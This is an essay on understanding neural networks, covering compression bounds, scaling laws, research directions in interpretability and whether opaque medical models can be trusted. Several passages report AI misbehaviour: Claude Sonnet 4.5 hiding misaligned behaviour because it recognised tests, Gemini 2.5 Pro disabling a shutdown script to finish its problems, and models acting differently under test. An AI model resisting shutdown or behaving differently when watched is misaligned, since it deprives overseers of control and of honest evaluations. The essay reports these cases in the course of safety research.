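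Part of that bulk may be incompressible, as Lillicrap and Kording suspected. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained language models on randomly generated biographies and found that the models could store about two bits of factual information per weight. Random birthdays and employers can't be described more briefly than by listing them, so a full description of a model that has learned them can't be shorter than that list. Real facts are less random, but many, such as people's dates of birth, still have to be stored individually.

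Compression also helps to explain why networks work on cases they have not seen. Few short descriptions exist, so if a network with a short description fits thousands of examples, it is unlikely to have done so by luck. For n training examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

```
error on new cases ≤ error on training cases
                     + √( (length in bits × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )
```

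Length here means the number of bits needed to describe the network in a code chosen before training. For the 41,479 mammograms, a guarantee with 95 per cent confidence that the two error rates differ by at most 5 percentage points requires a description of under 300 bits. An 18-layer network has millions of weights, and nobody has described one in 300 bits. The breast-density network nonetheless agreed with experts on 94 per cent of cases. Good performance on new cases doesn't guarantee that a network has a short description.

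In 2024 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues compressed language models the size of GPT-2 far enough to guarantee that they would predict unseen text better than random guessing. Unexpectedly, the larger models were more compressible than the smaller ones. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to a model's complexity. Even so, the compressed models were still far too long for a person to read.

### Doubters and optimists

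Several prominent researchers have doubted that anyone will fully explain large networks. Hyperdimensional quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic as saying that much of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". The essay also offers steam engines as a reason for hope, since people built them before understanding them and the engines led to thermodynamics. Many optimists take thermodynamics as their model because it describes a gas of trillions of trillions of atoms with a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure.

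Lillicrap and Kording thought it misleading to compare brains to a gas. The atoms in a gas are interchangeable and soon lose all trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry the effects of a lifetime. A network's weights are also the product of a long history, and swapping two of them at random usually does harm. Another problem is that thermodynamics predicts the pressure in a cylinder but not the path of one atom. A comparable theory of networks might predict how a model's error rate falls as the model grows, but still not explain one patient's diagnosis.

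According to Hyperdimensional, Cammarata left interpretability pessimistic about its prospects but now thinks it may become tractable soon, with AI agents doing much of the analysis. He claims that a network's parts are readable, not that there are few of them, so his view is compatible with Lillicrap and Kording's. They also allowed that a more capable AI might understand a network that no human could.

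In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a different kind of system, a "Scientist AI" that would produce explicit theories to explain its observations, then use them to answer questions and attach a probability to each answer. A doctor could inspect the theory behind a diagnosis. But the system would still rely heavily on neural networks to find theories and draw conclusions from them, and a complete theory of a complicated disease might itself be long.

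Optimists could settle the matter for a particular network by producing a short program that does the same job, but doubters have no equivalent way to show that no such program exists. Lillicrap and Kording suggested looking for a proof that people can't meaningfully understand a network trained on a complex task, but a theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in the 1970s rules out the most direct approach. For any consistent set of mathematical axioms, there is a length beyond which no proof from those axioms can establish that a particular object lacks a shorter description. Almost every long list of random numbers lacks one, but we can never prove that a particular list does, and the same limit applies to a file of several billion weights.

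## Do understanding and trust require a short formula?

Nobody can prove that a particular large network lacks a short description, so the search for one could continue indefinitely. Hospitals and companies will use networks in the meantime, and several research groups now pursue kinds of understanding that don't require such a description.

### A theory of training

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, by Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), proposes a "learning mechanics" that would describe how networks learn, mostly through averages over many weights and examples. They do not want it to describe everything, since a map as detailed as the world would be useless.

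The best-known regularity of this kind is the scaling law. A network's loss, which measures how badly it predicts new data, falls smoothly as the network grows:

```
loss ∝ (number of weights)^(−α)
```

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured an exponent α of about 0.076 for language models in 2020. Using ten times as many weights therefore cut the loss by about 16 per cent, given enough data and computing power. The loss follows similar laws as data and computing power increase. Nobody can yet predict the exponents reliably from first principles.

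Researchers understand another regularity better. Picture training as walking down into a valley, with steps proportional to the slope. If η sets the size of the steps and s is the curvature of the valley, each step changes the distance from the bottom like this:

```
new distance = (1 − η·s) × old distance
```

With a step size of η = 0.1, a curvature of 19 multiplies the distance to the minimum by −0.9, so each step overshoots but lands a little closer. A curvature of 21 multiplies it by −1.1, so each step lands further away. The threshold is 2/η, here 20. When researchers train real networks on all the examples at every step, the sharpest curvature typically climbs to about 2/η and stays there, because overshooting pushes the weights towards regions of lower curvature.

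Results like these already save money, because engineers can tune the step size on a small network and reuse it on a large one. A scaling law might also let them estimate how many more X-rays a diagnosis network would need to reduce its error rate by a tenth. The law would not explain any one patient's diagnosis, and Simon and colleagues accept that their theory will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning without help from interpretability research. They hope it will eventually explain why particular mechanisms form during training. A hospital could then predict, before training, whether its records were likely to produce a neuron like h2, but no existing theory makes this possible.

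### Explaining enough for one purpose

Another approach is to explain only the part of a network's behaviour that someone has asked about. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues, announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team was moving in this direction. The team had aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely, but it now considers that goal far out of reach and measures progress by practical tasks whose results it can check.

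In the team's favourite example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests because it had become much better at recognising tests. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's activations on two prompts, one saying it was in a test and the other saying it was talking to a real user, then subtracted one set from the other. When they removed the resulting direction from the model's activations during the tests, it misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than this single subtraction.

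In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. DeepMind's researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was treating two instructions as contradictory. They added a statement that shutdown took priority over the problems, and the model then complied every time. This explanation of the model's behaviour meets Woodward's standard for a causal explanation, even though it doesn't refer to neurons.

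It also depended on the model writing down its reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is one reason Lindsey wants tools that inspect activations directly. Anthropic's team has nonetheless shifted, much as DeepMind's did, from a long-term attempt to understand networks fully towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

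With a partial explanation, we can't be sure that nothing important is missing. In an interview with Nanda recorded in July 2025, Wiblin summarises a more modest aim as picking up 90 per cent of the concepts a model is using 90 per cent of the time. A tool that could detect nine concepts in ten, and picked up each of those on nine occasions in ten, would detect about 81 per cent of all uses. That might satisfy a doctor who wanted to know what had contributed to a diagnosis. But if "portable scanner" were one of the concepts the tool could not detect, examining more patients would never reveal it.

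Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published the same month as DeepMind's announcement. Gao argues that researchers are finding simpler and more faithful circuits, and that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. DeepMind's team doesn't want such work to stop. The two sides disagree mainly about how soon it will produce useful results, and the team concedes that the ambitious approach might prove right with more time and investment.

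### An account too long to read

A complete explanation might also be one that nobody reads from beginning to end. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons. Describing each in 50 words, enough to cover both of its poles, would take about 82 million words. A person reading eight hours a day would need nearly two years to finish, and the descriptions would still not explain how the neurons work together.

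People already use long records by looking up the parts they need. The human genome has about three billion letters, but a geneticist checking whether a patient carries a dangerous variant looks up one short stretch. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and published the descriptions as a searchable atlas.

The atlas might be easier to use if few neurons mattered to each answer. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026), reports that the Goodfire team found that pruning the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. If the same proportion held for Qwen3-32B, each word would still involve about 130,000 neurons, and a person or program would have to select from these before a doctor saw anything.

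Other researchers train a model to do the selecting. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* presents Predictive Concept Decoders. One part of the decoder compresses a network's activations into a short list of active concepts, and another uses the list to answer questions in ordinary language about what the network will do. The designers can score the answers against what the network then does. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own activations into readable text.

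A post called *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced such a translation, and that the translating model may invent what it reports. This is a serious problem if people treat the text as the explanation, but less so if they treat it as a hypothesis to test. When a translation mentions the portable scanner, an engineer can change that input and rerun the network. Omissions are harder to catch, because a translation that lists only fever and opacity as the basis for a diagnosis gives the engineer no hint of what else to change.

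### What a formula would reveal

The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguished three kinds of transparency in 2020, and a short formula provides only the first.

| Kind of transparency | What a person knows | In the toy diagnosis network |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | How the algorithm works as a whole | "Opacity, with a fever or a portable scan" |
| Structural | How the code carries out the algorithm | The equations for h1, h2 and the score, as written in the program |
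| Run | What happened on a particular occasion, including the data and hardware | The inputs, activations and score for one patient |

A printout of every activation gives almost complete run transparency, but people who ask for a formula usually want functional transparency. Some faults are visible only in the run. Suppose the hospital's software enters 1 for "portable scanner" whenever staff leave that box blank. A patient with an opacity and nothing else then gets a score of 1 and the output "pneumonia". The formula and the network's code are both correct, but the record of the run shows a 1 for "portable scanner" when no portable scanner was used.

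A formula doesn't guarantee functional transparency either. Henk de Regt, in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), calls a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculations. Someone who knows that a gas consists of moving molecules can see that heating it in a closed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Anyone who reads the toy network's rule can see just as easily that a clear X-ray will always produce "no pneumonia". The 78 exact formulas for telling boots from bags fail de Regt's test, because nobody could foresee any of their consequences by looking at their 61,000 coefficients.

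On de Regt's account, intelligibility also depends on the skills of the people using a theory. Many of Newton's contemporaries found it unintelligible that gravity could act across empty space, but later physicists got used to it. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues expect that the workings of neural networks will likewise probably seem less mysterious to people who train them every day. That may help engineers, but a patient who encounters a network only once has no chance to develop the skill.

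### From the model to the disease

A doctor may care more about using the network to understand a disease than about understanding the network itself. Emily Sullivan argued in "Understanding from Machine Learning Models" (2022) that "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about, limits this kind of understanding more than the network's complexity does.

She compares two equally opaque networks, one that classifies skin lesions and one that claims to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Doctors have extensive independent evidence that a lesion's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so the first network can add to their understanding. There is very little evidence for the theory that was supposed to connect faces with orientation, so the second network can't add to understanding, however accurate it is. A readable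 formula for it would not supply that evidence.

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) separates the two issues similarly. It defines interpretability by a model's form, regardless of the data or what anyone knows about the subject. By that definition, a model could be perfectly interpretable even if we learn nothing about the world from it.

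Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied to Sullivan in "The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning". They accept that an opaque model can give understanding in a weak sense, such as a grasp of which things go together. But they argue that a person also has to understand the model to explain why something happens.

The skin network provides some support for them. In 2018 several of the researchers who had built it reported that it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Dermatologists often place a ruler beside a lesion that worries them. The evidence linking a lesion's appearance to cancer hadn't changed, but the network was partly responding to the ruler. Someone has to know at least roughly what a network responds to before they can tell whether such evidence applies to it.

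Sullivan could accept this, because she thinks people need some high-level knowledge of how a model works, but not the details. Her disagreement with her critics is then fairly small. A sentence such as "it responds to rulers" gives far less detail than a formula, and researchers could discover it by covering the rulers and running the network again.

Networks can predict how cells in the visual system will respond to new images, but scientists disagree about whether this explains vision. Drawing on Sullivan's distinction, Colaço and colleagues suggest that scientists who doubt it because they can't follow the network should look to interpretability research. They think research on why networks generalise from their training data may be more informative for scientists whose doubt comes from not seeing how the network corresponds to the brain.

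### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Trust may require less than understanding. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has always relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for most of a century before anyone discovered how it works, and they are still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is poor, as it often is in medicine, a system's accuracy on a well-defined task matters more than an explanation of how the system works.

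Plausible explanations can also be dangerous. In the 1980s doctors gave encainide and flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks, because the drugs suppressed a kind of irregular heartbeat associated with sudden death. But in a randomised trial published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

Maya Krishnan reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in "Against Interpretability" (2020). People want interpretability as a means to ends such as justified belief or freedom from discrimination, and she argues that there are often better ways to achieve these ends. For instance, one can check for discrimination by examining the training data and comparing outcomes between groups. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that current methods are unlikely to provide trustworthy explanations for individual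 patients. They recommend thorough testing and would keep explanation methods mainly for developers and auditors. The randomised trial in which heat maps did little to protect clinicians from a biased model supports their view.

The comparison with drugs is weaker than it looks, however, because a network's accuracy can depend heavily on where people use it. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. On new images from the two hospital systems that had supplied the training data, one network ranked a patient with pneumonia above a patient without it 93 per cent of the time. At a third hospital system, the figure fell to 82 per cent. Networks could also identify an X-ray's source among the first two systems with more than 99.9 per cent accuracy, so they could have used the hospital as a clue. London's supporters can fairly say that testing exposed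 the weakness, but if nobody knows what a network relies on, each new hospital and each new scanner needs a new test.

Testing can also miss rare failures. If a network makes no dangerous mistakes on 3,000 patients, we can be 95 per cent confident that its rate of such mistakes is below one per thousand, but only among similar patients. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a general-purpose model in every situation it might meet. Unlike drugs, such models may also recognise a test and behave differently. In one study, models prone to thinking about how a test worked respected warnings less often in tests than in ordinary use, though one might fear the opposite. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in ordinary use, so the tests were informative even though their absolute figures were inaccurate.

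### Models simple enough to read

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can read, rather than trust a black box or try to explain it. She anticipated Rao's point that a simpler explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. One of her example models uses three short rules about age, sex and previous offences to predict whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system used in American courts that may draw on more than 100 factors.

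Her case is strongest when a model has learned a pattern that is true of the records but would be disastrous to act on. In the 1990s researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that low-risk patients could be treated at home. A program that learned readable rules produced one linking asthma to a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. Testing the rule on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed it. A neural network was the most accurate model available, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients, because it might have learned the same pattern and others that nobody had noticed.

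This case also shows a limit of London's comparison between drug trials and accuracy tests. A drug trial measures what happens when doctors give people the drug, whereas an accuracy test measures only how well a model predicts what happened when doctors weren't using it. A proper equivalent would have been a trial in which doctors used the model to decide whom to send home. That trial might have exposed the asthma problem through patients' deaths, but reading the rule exposed it without harming anyone.

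The accuracy lost by using a readable model depends on the data. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia problem with a model that adds up one curve for each factor, plus some terms for pairs of factors. A doctor can look at every curve and remove the one for asthma. In 2024 Jon Donnelly and colleagues simplified a breast cancer network called Mirai. Their version, AsymMirai, bases its prediction on differences between matching areas of the left and right breasts. The scores below measure how often a model ranks a patient who had the outcome above one who did not.

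| Prediction | More readable model | Less readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia, from patient records | 0.86 | 0.85 (a large collection of decision trees) |
| Breast cancer within one year, from mammograms | 0.79 | 0.84 (Mirai) |
| Breast cancer within five years, from mammograms | 0.66 | 0.71 (Mirai) |

The result in the first row is typical of tabular data. In a 2025 paper, Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared models on 20 such datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. Mammograms are harder to model readably. AsymMirai scored about five points lower than Mirai, and it is only partly readable because it compares the two breasts using features from Mirai's own layers. A radiologist can see where the breasts differ, but not always what the difference consists of.

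Interpretability requires a much larger sacrifice in language models. In 2025 Gao and colleagues trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, and found circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar loss. They estimated that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability. Rudin's advice to use interpretable models is easy to follow for a credit score or a risk score based on blood tests. Following it for reading X-rays may mean accepting more missed diagnoses, and nobody can currently follow it for a general-purpose chatbot.

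### Experts who cannot state a formula

People who defend opaque networks often reply that doctors are opaque too. A radiologist can't list the weights behind a judgement, and the reasons they give may not be the real ones. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. They picked the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that demanding more of machines than of people is a double standard.

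A formula may exist even when experts can't state it. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinical psychologists who had used a personality questionnaire to judge whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a weighted sum of the 11 questionnaire scores to each psychologist's judgements. The sums were generally more accurate than the psychologists, probably because they applied the same weights every time. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies and found that formulas usually matched or beat expert judgement. Most of these judgements, like Rudin's best examples, used information that fits in a table.

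People have long trusted experts without a formula for their judgments, sometimes more than the experts deserved. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had disagreed for years about expert intuition, agreed in 2009 on when it is reliable. The environment has to be regular enough to learn from, and the expert needs long practice with good feedback, but not a confident manner or a fluent explanation.

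Those conditions apply reasonably well to networks. A network trained on laboratory results gets better feedback than one trained to match radiologists' readings, which may learn to repeat the radiologists' mistakes.

But the comparison leaves out two reasons a doctor is easier to trust. Other doctors know roughly how a colleague is likely to go wrong, because they learned from similar textbooks and have similar eyesight. A network can be excellent on most X-rays and then fail because of a ruler or a label that no radiologist would have considered. Doctors also make partly independent mistakes, so a second opinion often catches the first doctor's error. If 500 hospitals use the same network, they all have the same flaw, and running it again doesn't help.

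Networks also have an advantage over doctors because they are easier to test. In minutes, an engineer can show a network the same X-ray a thousand times with one detail changed, and the network will have no memory of the previous version. Nobody can do this with a radiologist. Because this evidence is so much easier to get for networks, it is reasonable to demand more of it than we do for doctors.
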